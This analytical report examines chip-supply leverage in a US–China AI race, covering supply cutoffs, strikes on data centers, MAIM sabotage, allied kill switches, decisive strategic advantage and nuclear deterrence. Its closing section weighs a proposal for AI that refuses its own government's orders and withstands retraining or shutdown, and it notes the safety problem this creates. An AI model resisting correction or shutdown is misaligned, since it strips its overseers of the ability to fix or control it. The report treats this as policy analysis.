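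A chip cutoff could put the United States in a milder version of Japan's position. It would start with far more computing power than China, but its stock would shrink by about 9% a year as chips failed. If China's stock doubled every year, China would catch up in about two and a half years. Washington would therefore have its own reason to act while it was still ahead, so a holder that cuts off supply early may make the United States a more dangerous opponent.

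### Asking early

In a 2026 newsletter post, the research group Forethought draws a more peaceful lesson from the same logic for middle powers, especially democracies with some influence over AI. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, making the United States economically dominant. It advises these countries to make demands early and keep making them, because they will be able to ask for less as the United States gets further ahead.

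According to the post, these countries have bargaining power because the United States needs them to beat China. The post recommends that they seek continued access to the best American AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they would keep supplying chips and equipment and give diplomatic and military support. It also recommends that they be willing to sell to China instead if Washington refused.

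This advice has an advantage that the post doesn't spell out. In the expected-cost rule, a threat works more easily when V, the value of the concession, is small. A leader that isn't sure superintelligence is coming thinks it gives up little by promising to share it, so V may be at its lowest now.

The demand is still hard to press. Even according to the post, threatening to supply China is far outside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can seriously propose. The threat also works only if China is a credible alternative, and for several of these countries it isn't. Taiwan can hardly threaten to side with a government that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American forces for their defense. These countries might tolerate the lag in China's models, but China may not have enough computing power to serve several large foreign economies in addition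 to its own.

Another obstacle is that most governments don't seem to expect superintelligence soon. If they did, they would have every reason to take this risk. They may be convinced only after AI has visibly transformed the American economy, and by then their chips could matter much less. The post therefore includes alerting middle powers to superintelligence in its plan, but concedes that this could also speed up the race to develop it.

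Making demands can also weaken a state's leverage. Ketagalan Media writes of Taiwan that "centrality invites redundancy". Supply threats sped up the search for substitutes in all four historical cases in the previous section, and an open demand from South Korea or Taiwan would probably persuade Washington to pay for more fabs and memory plants at home. A modest, private request for access, tied to continued supply, would carry less of this risk than an ultimatum.

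Using the threat early can fail outright. In 1861 the American Confederacy held back its cotton, expecting shortages at British textile mills to force Britain to recognize it as a country. But the mills had large stocks after several good harvests, and merchants later bought more cotton from India and Egypt. Britain never recognized the Confederacy, which lost export income it badly needed. The South acted when its cotton was most important to Britain, but it had paid too little attention to the mills' stocks.

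### What the leader gains by waiting

The leader, by contrast, usually does best to put off a confrontation, because each year without a crisis brings more installed chips, more plants outside Taiwan and probably better software. The danger is that the holder can see this too and may act early as a result.

Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from limiting its new strength, or transferring some of it, if that removes its rival's reason to attack. European powers used to do this with land through a practice known as "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some as well.

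The nearest equivalent for chips would be to let China buy good accelerators made in Taiwan. That would narrow the gap in AI and give China more to lose if the fabs were destroyed. Washington allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, for whatever mix of reasons, and Beijing restricted imports of both. Compensation doesn't work if the other side sees it as a new form of dependence. Selling the chips would also strengthen the rival the leader fears most.

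Middle powers are easier to reassure, because the leader wants their help. *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, a review of Joshua Shifrinson's book *Rising Titans, Falling Giants*, describes his finding that rising powers sometimes support a declining state when this serves their own strategic interests. The United States has such an interest in Japan and South Korea while it competes with China, but that interest would weaken if it won the competition decisively.

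The leader can also relocate production quietly. The Trump administration has instead publicized its 40% target for American fabs and used TSMC's Arizona site to advertise progress. Beijing can use a public target with a date to judge how long it has to act, and Taiwan can use it to judge how long it has to bargain. A leader worried about provoking either would make fewer promises and build capacity steadily, which Powell's condition treats as less dangerous. It can't hide the fabs, since TSMC has to report to shareholders and apply for permits, but it can avoid presenting them as the end of its need for Taiwan.

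Liu reports that Taiwanese officials describe the island as a "battery" for American re-industrialization, while critics at home worry that moving too much advanced production and research abroad will erode the silicon shield. Senior science officials want the newest research kept in Taiwan. If they succeed, Taiwan's leverage will fade more slowly, so Taiwan will have less reason to rush to use it in any one year. But the AI leader will stay exposed to a Chinese attack on Taiwan for longer, with more years in which something else could start a war.

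### Agreements that could outlast the leverage

An agreement can prevent a fight without preserving all of the holder's leverage. In the worked example, suppose the leader gives the holder 50 in the first year, as it would have to anyway. It then needs to guarantee a little under 17 a year for the other nine years to match what the holder would get by acting. The holder could extract 10 of that by itself, so only about 7 a year has to come from something the leader can't easily take back.

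Ordinary promises don't meet that standard. Powell lists the fact that one Congress can't bind the next among the causes of this kind of problem, and trade policy changes even more easily than law. Under the January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies promised to invest in the United States, and Washington capped a tariff in return. The fabs will still be in Arizona in ten years, and Taiwan can't get that investment back, but a president could try to raise the tariff long before then.

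The United States formalized the Pax Silica Declaration the same month. According to the Stimson Center, its signatories by April 2026 included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and Taiwan supports it. The declaration makes the semiconductor supply chain a shared priority, which suits the United States while it depends on these countries. Unless the members add specific commitments to it, nothing obliges the United States to give their interests the same attention once it can make its own chips.

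The simplest way around the problem is for a holder to ask for full compensation, in money, weapons or finished accelerators, before it gives up anything. The leader can't renege on what it has already delivered, but accelerators wear out and fall behind newer ones, so this works better for a few years than for decades.

Forethought suggests that middle powers host secure data centers for leading American AI companies in return for guaranteed access. This resembles Fearon's transfer of the sources of power. The host would have the building, the electricity supply and the chips on its territory, and the company would gain some independence from Washington. But the host couldn't make the company install newer models, and the United States could forbid the company from installing them.

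Investment could also help. Forethought proposes that middle powers buy large stakes in AI companies once their shares are publicly traded, with access guarantees as part of the deal. The shares look fairly secure, because the American government would frighten other investors if it confiscated allies' holdings. The access guarantees are weaker, since a national security order could override them without affecting the shares. A country that mainly wants a share of the profits can therefore get a more reliable deal than one that wants military AI.

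Some of Forethought's other ideas, such as kill switches on American data centers and superintelligence designed to refuse to crush other states, are meant to restrain the leader once it no longer needs its suppliers. Governments would find these far harder to negotiate than a data center contract.

Deals that rely on continuing trade should last longest with the suppliers that the leader would take longest to replace. Fabs in Arizona will reduce the United States' need for Taiwanese processors, but not for Dutch, Japanese and Korean suppliers. A deal exchanging chip supplies for AI access might therefore last several years longer for the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea than for Taiwan. Taiwan has the most to gain from getting benefits early, and from insisting on benefits that the United States can't take back.

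## Do data centers become the hostage once the chips are installed?

A leader that made all its own chips would still need data centers to run them. A chip cutoff stops the leader's computing power from growing, while the loss of data centers removes computing power it already has, along with every service that runs on it. Losing data centers does more harm as the leader's economy and armed forces come to rely on AI.

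### Losing growth and losing stock

The delay model from earlier can compare the two. Suppose a leader loses a share s of its installed chips today, while new chips keep arriving on the old schedule. It reaches its goal after t years, where

(G^t − s) × A^t = K

As before, G is the yearly growth of the stock, A is the yearly software gain, and K is the multiple of its current effective compute that the leader still needs. The table sets G and A to 3 and assumes 9% of the chips fail each year once deliveries stop. Each figure is how much later the leader reaches the goal than it would have undisturbed.

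| Growth still needed (K) | All new chips stop | A fifth of installed chips lost | Half of installed chips lost | Half lost and new chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 month | 3 months | 8 months |
| 2× | 4.5 months | 3 weeks | 2 months | 13 months |
| 10× | 1.2 years | 1.5 weeks | 4 weeks | 1.9 years |

Losing its data centers hurts a leader most when it already has the computing power it needs, which is also when a chip cutoff has no effect. A leader still far from its goal has to grow its stock of chips several times over anyway, so the chips lost with the data centers would end up as a small part of the total.

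The delays are short as long as the fabs keep working. Even after losing half its chips, a leader whose stock was tripling every year can replace them in about four and a half months. If its stock was growing only 1.5× per year, that takes a full year. If deliveries stop too, nothing replaces the lost chips, and the combined delay is longer than the sum of the two separate delays. Fabs and packaging plants on the leader's own soil therefore protect it against attacks on its data centers as well as against a blockade.

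The model leaves out the immediate harm of losing a data center. Its services stop the same day unless the operator can move them elsewhere, whereas a chip cutoff leaves existing AI services running.

### Why this threat is harder to make

So far this report has assumed that p, the chance that the holder carries out its threat, is fixed. That assumption doesn't work for data centers. South Korea can refuse to sell memory without using force, but it would have to sabotage a data center in Ohio to shut it down, and that would be an attack on the leader's own territory.

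Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Allies that depend on US protection are even less likely to threaten American data centers.

So the loss may be bigger than in a cutoff, but the threat is less believable. If the loss doubled while the leader's estimate of p fell from 25% to 10%, its expected loss would fall by a fifth.

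### The data centers hit in the Gulf

In 2026 a state attacked an American company's data centers, though not on American soil. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, on March 1. AWS said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone had landed near a third in Bahrain, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-center reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

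AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers, so that if one zone fails, the others should be able to take over. The strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline. In Bahrain, customers kept some access until April, when a second zone failed. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026), on April 30 AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted.

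Six and a half months after the strikes, AWS still couldn't restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the UAE zones, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), which draws on a status update seen by Reuters. AWS said the damage went beyond what its backup arrangements could withstand, and that it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

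Repairs may be slower in a war zone, and AWS may have delayed them for reasons unrelated to the damage. But the outage had already lasted about half as long as it takes to build some very large AI data centers. GlobeSt (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts construction times for such data centers at just over one year to about 3.6 years. Even the top of that range is shorter than the five years TSMC has allowed for building a new American fab and bringing it to full output.

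Most AWS customers in Bahrain had moved to other regions before the second zone failed. Customers protected themselves by spreading work across continents rather than within one region. An AI developer could copy its models elsewhere just as easily, but it would need spare accelerators there to run them.

The strikes are weak evidence that a state would attack data centers to hold back a rival's AI. Iran was already at war, and these sites provided general cloud services such as storage and databases. But the strikes do show that a government at war will treat an American company's data centers in a third country as targets. That matters for plans to put more of the leader's chips abroad. In June, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's site in the UAE would have 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, which would make it one of the largest in the world.

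### How concentrated is American computing power?

The leader could lose more at once if its chips are concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI's map of large AI data centers covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, spread over 86 sites that averaged about half a percent each. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research, so the sites it has missed are probably smaller on average.

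By late November, the five largest sites, all in the United States, held about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. The table's estimates of the computing power running in the country come from the 2.5× growth trend, the 72% American share and an installation delay of one to two quarters. The last row uses site plans that Epoch AI published in June.

| Date | Five largest American sites (million H100-equivalents) | Running in the United States (million) | Share in the five largest |
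|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.7 | 8.6–11.5 | 14–19% |
| Late November 2026 | 4.9 | 22–28 | 17–22% |
| Start of 2028 (projected) | 12.2 | 61–77 | 16–20% |

The five largest sites therefore hold roughly a fifth of the leader's computing power, and the largest alone holds 5–7%. On the same trend, the country takes two to three months to install as much computing power as all five hold.

Chips don't seem to be getting much more or less concentrated as the total stock grows. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the total stock, and if that continued, the largest site's share would rise by about 30% each year. But the sites planned for 2028 would only keep pace with the total, and those plans may slip. Two sites that Epoch AI expected in June to hold about a million H100-equivalents each by mid-November hadn't reached that size by the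 end of November. If chip sales slowed while the planned sites opened on time, the largest site's share would rise.

A single developer is more exposed than the country. OpenAI's largest site had about 1 million H100-equivalents in late November. If the company's total computing power had kept quadrupling each year, it would have had about 6 million by then, with about a sixth at that site. Developers also have a reason to keep building large sites, since a large training run is easier in one place.

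### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known strategy built on this vulnerability is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), starts from the claim that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could let one state overpower all the others. It argues that rivals would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and that a state expecting this would hold back from trying. The name copies Mutual Assured Destruction, in which each nuclear power knows that the other could destroy it in return, but MAIM relies on preventive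 sabotage rather than retaliation.

The MAIM proposal includes an escalation ladder, running from covert sabotage through cyberattacks and physical attacks to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side time to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want large data centers built away from cities and rivals able to inspect each other's projects. They present MAIM mainly as a description of what states will do anyway, and say they aren't calling for attacks.

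The most serious objection may be that giving up an AI program hurts a state about as much as losing it to sabotage, as Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued. Under the expected-cost rule, this means L equals V, so the leader does better to continue unless sabotage is certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can help without stopping all AI development, because states can aim their threats at especially dangerous methods and push rivals toward safer ones. This is a good partial answer because it makes V smaller. A leader that defied the threat would risk its whole program for one kind of research, which is worth much less. But the leader must also believe that its rival can tell the dangerous research from the rest and will leave the rest alone.

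So a lot depends on where the red line is. Hendrycks and Khoja draw it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this leaves almost no time to react, since a state would act only once its rival had started the recursion. Progress toward that point is also gradual, so it is hard to say when a rival should object. Anthropic's figures show its AI leading a growing share of the company's research but doing none of it fully autonomously.

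Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be exact. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody seems willing to test it. They say most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, while David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks. If Abecassis is right, whoever threatened the data centers would have to act much earlier, on worse information, to carry out the threat in time.

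A rival also has to know how capable the leader's AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Satellite images can show how many buildings there are, but not how capable the model inside is. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat needs a red line that the rival can monitor, and the rival can't monitor it without inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as cutting off chip exports, which at least doesn't require knowing what a rival's model can do.

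Wildeford and Delaney add that a leader could hide or bury its data centers, train models across many sites and rebuild what it lost. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's sites are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time a developer could have spent competing. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centers after the Iranian strikes, so the lost time may not deter everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy*'s defenders would see a rush underground as a warning in itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions that if hardening succeeds against cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left and the standoff would become much less stable.

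MIRI's author has also played tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either. The exercises are a small sample, but the delay model gives a similar result. In that model, losing half its chips delays a leader with working fabs by at most three months if its software improves quickly.

MIRI suggests moving the red line back to chip manufacturing or to the building of large clusters, which outsiders can watch. That would make fabs central again, and the threat would weaken as more of them opened in the United States.

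RAND has also published alternatives that would reduce the vulnerability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja think a secretive, heavily protected race would frighten rivals into acting sooner. Both sides could be right, since hardening its sites may make a leader safer in the end but put it in more danger until the work is finished.

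### A kill switch in exchange for chips

The leader could agree in advance to give allies a way to destroy its data centers, so that they would not need to threaten an attack. Forethought's 2026 post on middle powers suggests giving allies kill switches on American data centers, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project. The switches would be meant to stop the United States, once it had superintelligence, from backing out of a deal that trades chips for AI access. If it withdrew access, the allies could destroy the data centers.

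This would replace a hold over new chips with a hold over installed ones, and the new hold would be strongest when a cutoff no longer mattered. It would also become more valuable to the allies as the American economy came to depend on AI. The allies could use it without crossing an ocean or defeating any defenses, which makes the threat more believable.

A switch that only turned the chips off would be a better bargaining tool than destroying data centers, which the post discusses. The allies could turn the chips back on if the United States restored access, so they would still have leverage after using the switch.

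It would also matter who could press the switch. Suppose four allies hold it, each with a 70% chance of being willing to use it after a betrayal and a 1% chance in any year of trying to use it by mistake. These chances are invented and assumed to be independent.

| Allies needed to trigger it | Chance they act after a betrayal | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 4% |
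| Any three | 65% | About 4 in a million |
| All four | 24% | 1 in 100 million |

Requiring three of the four looks like a reasonable compromise, but the mistakes wouldn't be independent if someone hacked the switch itself, and China would have a strong reason to try. The United States would be building a single point of failure into its most valuable infrastructure and trusting several foreign governments to protect it.

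An American president would have other reasons to refuse. The switch would give foreign governments a veto over the country's economy, and perhaps its armed forces, which would be very hard to defend to voters. The allies might use it to win unrelated disputes over trade or troop deployments. The United States would also have to let inspectors into its most secret sites, since the allies would want proof that nobody had disabled the switch.

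Washington might still agree to a limited version if it badly needed chips and thought a promise alone wouldn't get them. The allies would then need switches in new data centers too. If American computing power kept tripling every year and new data centers came without switches, the ones that had them would hold only a third of it after one year and a ninth after two. The allies can insist on a switch in every new data center as long as they supply parts the United States can't replace. Once it can replace them, adding switches would depend on American goodwill, which the switches were supposed to make unnecessary.

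Forethought expects governments to consider kill switches only once most of the world has understood what superintelligence could do. By then Taiwan may have little left to offer in exchange, but the Netherlands and South Korea could probably still ask for kill switches because their products are harder to replace.

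## Does any leverage survive a decisive advantage?

Control over chips or data centers gives little leverage against a leader strong enough to ignore it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called that position a "decisive strategic advantage". By his definition, quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an actor has this advantage when its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

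Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace complained in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the phrase "decisive advantage" lumps different things together. Three of these matter to a country that supplies chips: whether the leader's armed forces are much stronger than everyone else's, whether its economy outweighs the rest of the world's, and whether it can do without foreign supplies.

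A state can have one of these without the others. The United States was far stronger than the Taliban and still lost in Afghanistan. Its economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but it has little influence over Russia on matters Russian leaders consider vital. It leads in AI today while buying memory from South Korea and relying on Dutch lithography machines.

Forethought describes how a leader could become economically dominant without attacking anyone. If AI lets a country turn its output into more workers, growth could speed up as the economy gets bigger, so the larger of two separate economies would keep pulling away. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world, trading together, would outgrow it unless it first passed half. Forethought thinks that is plausible for a country that leads in AI. Even then, it couldn't make everything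 it needs. For example, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could expand chipmaking alone.

Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if the state might plausibly use it to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. In the early Cold War, when the Soviet Union couldn't yet retaliate in kind, several American hawks wanted to strike first. Eisenhower balked at the expected deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." A chip supplier may therefore have more room to bargain than the balance of forces suggests.

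### Why leverage might vanish

The argument that a decisive advantage ends all leverage over chips rests on three claims: the leader already has the AI it needs to win, it can protect or replace its chip supply, and it can punish anyone who interferes. In the expected-cost rule, the first two reduce L, the loss from a cutoff, and the third reduces p, the chance that the holder goes through with one.

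If any of these claims were completely true, the threat would be worthless. More likely, each would be partly true, and the effects would multiply. In the first section's example, a $2 trillion loss and a 25% chance of a cutoff made the threat worth $500 billion. Suppose that superior AI halves the loss, new domestic plants halve it again, and fear of punishment cuts the chance to 10%. The threat is then worth $50 billion. That is too little to win the example's $300 billion concession, but it could still win a small one, which is all that supply threats have usually won.

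Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disrupting the leader's supply chain helps a lagging country only if it acts early, because a leader with a large enough lead will already have trained the AIs it needs. The delay model supports this for a leader with a fixed goal, especially if software keeps improving on existing chips, but not for a leader that must stay ahead of a rival that keeps building.

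Factories in Arizona may already fabricate enough processors to keep the leader's stock from shrinking, and packaging should follow in 2028 or 2029. But the leader would still import memory and lithography machines, and its other industries would still need Taiwanese chips.

Very fast growth would change this. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. If the leader's economy were doubling every year, it would regain its old size in about 19 months. If it were doubling every month, recovery would take about seven weeks, and the leader might well accept the loss for the sake of dominance. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

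Punishment would work best against the holders of leverage that are already most exposed. Washington could withdraw its protection from Taiwan or South Korea today, without superior AI, so new weapons would add less to this threat than they seem to. Force also wouldn't produce chips directly, since a leader that seized a Korean memory plant would still need its engineers. A Chinese blockade is different because China has nuclear weapons.

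### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

A nuclear state with a second-strike capability is very hard to conquer, because enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (March 2025) asked whether artificial general intelligence would end this protection. Dan Hendrycks told The Washington Times (March 2025) that a superintelligent system might make the oceans transparent, exposing submarines, or invent a new missile defense.

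Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably hold. In their 80,000 Hours interview, they describe three ways an attacker could defeat it: destroying all of the other side's weapons at once, cutting the communications needed to order retaliation, or shooting down the missiles launched in response.

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and the ocean is full of noise. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses a single submarine has failed. AI could help more with finding missile trucks, by searching satellite images, but the defender can respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks. Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may order them to retaliate if an attack destroys the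 country.

According to Winter-Levy, a missile defense system that might stop North Korea's missiles would cost the United States about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and would not stop Russia's. Nobody can rehearse an attack on every weapon a rival owns, so a president who ordered one would be risking the country on an untested plan.

Pimpale argues that the obstacles have always been cost, not physics, and that AI could remove them by the mid-2030s. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralizing it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses the contest. But much of the price of aerospace hardware covers design, testing and paperwork, which AI could do. If interceptors fell to $100,000 while a rival without good AI still paid $1 million per missile, the leader could afford to outbuild it.

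He also expects radar satellites to spot submarines' wakes and underwater drones to follow them. Accurate low-yield warheads could keep deaths to tens of thousands instead of tens of millions, which would weaken the taboo against using them.

Pimpale's numbers don't quite support this. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but his example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring his $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend roughly half to 70% of their money on research, development and overhead. Even if AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall only two- to threefold.

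The rest would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. His missile prices are only illustrations. Still, the argument depends on a much larger fall in cost than the accounts show.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* falls between these positions. It treats nuclear weapons mainly as a way to buy time, which helps only a country that can use the time. China could, because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and influence might decline even while its missiles still worked. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm or outlast.

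Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that dangerous windows could open if AI advanced faster than states could adapt. They also describe a dispute over how successful an attack would need to be. Many academics think letting even 10% of Russia's or China's warheads through would be a catastrophe, while American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20.

So China's deterrent would probably limit American punishment of a blockade into the 2030s, even if Pimpale is right about where the technology is going. Nuclear weapons do much less for the countries that make the parts, since Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have none of their own. Forethought advises middle powers to keep a second-strike capability, but Britain and France are the only American allies with nuclear forces.

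### What a dominant leader would still want

A leader can't easily test whether its advantage is decisive. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A claim that the country no longer needed its suppliers would raise similar doubts. If the leader were 80% sure that the claim was true, a supply cutoff that would cost $500 billion if it were false would still have an expected cost of $100 billion.

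The leader would also want to run its AI in offices, laboratories, factories and weapons, which takes far more chips than training it. If a cutoff began on the day training finished, a leader that had expected its computing power to triple annually would have 3% of the planned amount three years later. A leader that had expected 1.5× annual growth would have 22%. Better software would get more out of each chip, but the leader would still give up most of the work the missing chips could have done.

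An AI leader would also gain from willing partners. Forethought points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so the most profitable use of American AI might be to direct workers at a German factory in building better robots. American AI companies would compete for that business, and the German owners might keep much of the profit.

Leicht (2025) argues in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* that a leader can keep its models to itself if AI mainly strengthens armies, but if AI mainly strengthens economies, a lead benefits the leader only as the technology spreads at home and ideally among allies. Suppliers therefore keep more influence if AI's benefits are mostly economic.

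Washington still seeks such partners. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* counts 24 signatories to the US Pax Silica initiative on AI supply chains, including the European Union, which joined in late June 2026 after initial French opposition. But Brookings observes that middle powers join Washington's framework by default because they haven't built one of their own. If they would cooperate anyway, they can't demand much in return.

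Opinion at home could make some demands easier to grant. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites a poll in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's rapid development and 76% wanted regulation. He also reports that in 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-center projects worth $156 billion. A government that agreed to slow its largest training runs would give many voters what they already wanted, which lowers V, the value of the concession. A demand to share military AI would have less support, and voters might resent any foreign government that made threats.

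### The last useful years

Fielding what a superior AI invents takes time. The Trump administration estimates that its Golden Dome missile defense will take three years, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls that optimistic. Winter-Levy expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to lag behind any breakthrough. The main exception is intelligence analysis. AI could quickly get more out of data that the United States already collects, and rivals might not notice.

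In the meantime, the leader would have superior AI but still need imported chips to make full use of it. How long that lasts depends on the supplier:

| Imported supply | When the leader could do without it | Dependence if superior AI arrives in early 2028 | Dependence if it arrives in early 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese packaging | About 2030 | 2 years | Little or none |
| Foreign memory | 2.5 to 5 years after a crash program begins | 2.5–5 years | 2.5–5 years |
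| Dutch lithography machines | Unknown | Probably over 5 years | Probably over 5 years |

These are rough estimates. "Do without" means keeping the stock of chips from shrinking, not growing it as fast as before. The packaging date assumes the Arizona plants take a year to reach scale. For memory, the table uses TSMC's allowance of five years to build a new American fab and bring it to full output, or half that if AI speeds up every stage. It assumes that the leader starts building only when superior AI arrives. The lithography figure is a guess based on the decades ASML needed. Machines already installed would keep working for a while.

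The leader might also lose its lead before it becomes independent of imports. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. According to Ferguson, Anthropic expects others to match its Mythos model within six to 18 months, and wants American policy to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Even a 24-month lead is shorter than the fastest estimate for replacing foreign memory. Unless superior AI extended the lead by speeding up its own improvement, the United States would need imports for the whole time it was ahead.

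Those may be the last years in which chip suppliers can demand much. Before then, many governments won't believe that superior AI is coming. In those years, everyone can see what it does, a cutoff would still spoil most of the leader's plans, and the leader's new weapons aren't yet in place. Later, new plants reduce the loss from a cutoff, and new weapons make suppliers afraid to try one. But a leader that has seen what its AI can do will also value keeping it to itself more, which is a drawback of waiting.

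A forum commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small nation could do it with a long enough head start, unless others attacked it or imposed a "super strong trade embargo". Chip suppliers could impose much of that embargo, but only while the leader still needs them.

### Building restraint into the AI

Suppliers could use leverage that expires in a few years to get protection that lasts. Most deals for access to AI depend on the leader's continued goodwill. In the second stage of its 2026 plan for middle powers, Forethought proposes building the leader's commitment into the AI itself. Before the leader builds superintelligence, its allies would press for a design that refuses to attack them or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty. They would also ask for a slowdown, but Forethought thinks Washington might refuse, and a pause would only postpone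 the problem.

The United States might give up little by granting the demand. It could still grow as rich as it liked and leave its allies far behind economically, losing only the power to subjugate them, which the post's author assumes it doesn't much want. In return, the allies would keep cooperating, leave its data centers alone and make no nuclear threats. A more ambitious version would have the AI guarantee the allies equal access to the newest models, which would be a larger concession.

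The author seriously doubts that such a promise could bind anyone. For it to hold, the US government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, train a more powerful one, change the law or bomb the data centers that run it. An AI that could withstand all of that would hold military and political power permanently, which the author admits might seem insane to Americans. In practice, governments would probably hand over control gradually, and nobody could say when people had lost the power to take it back.

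Verification is just as hard. Inspectors might be able to check how a company trained a model, but the allies would need to know whether humans and other AIs together could overpower it. The author compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. There is also a safety problem, because an AI that can resist its makers' attempts to change its views on sovereignty can also resist their attempts to fix its other faults.

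A weaker version, in which the AI would refuse such orders but its owners could still retrain it, would avoid much of this. A government bent on conquest would need time to change the model and test the result, and some of the people doing the work might object or leak the plan. Forethought suggests starting with modest requests, such as transparency about the rules that powerful AIs in the US government follow and a requirement that military AI obey international law.

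The commitment could also have a time limit. If the AI had to refuse for only two years, the commitment could cover a period of very fast software progress on existing chips, when suppliers have the least influence. After that, the leader would want many more chips to expand its physical economy, and the suppliers could bargain over a renewal. Replacing foreign memory would take more than two years even by the shortest estimate, so South Korea would probably still have leverage when the commitment expired, but Taiwan might not.
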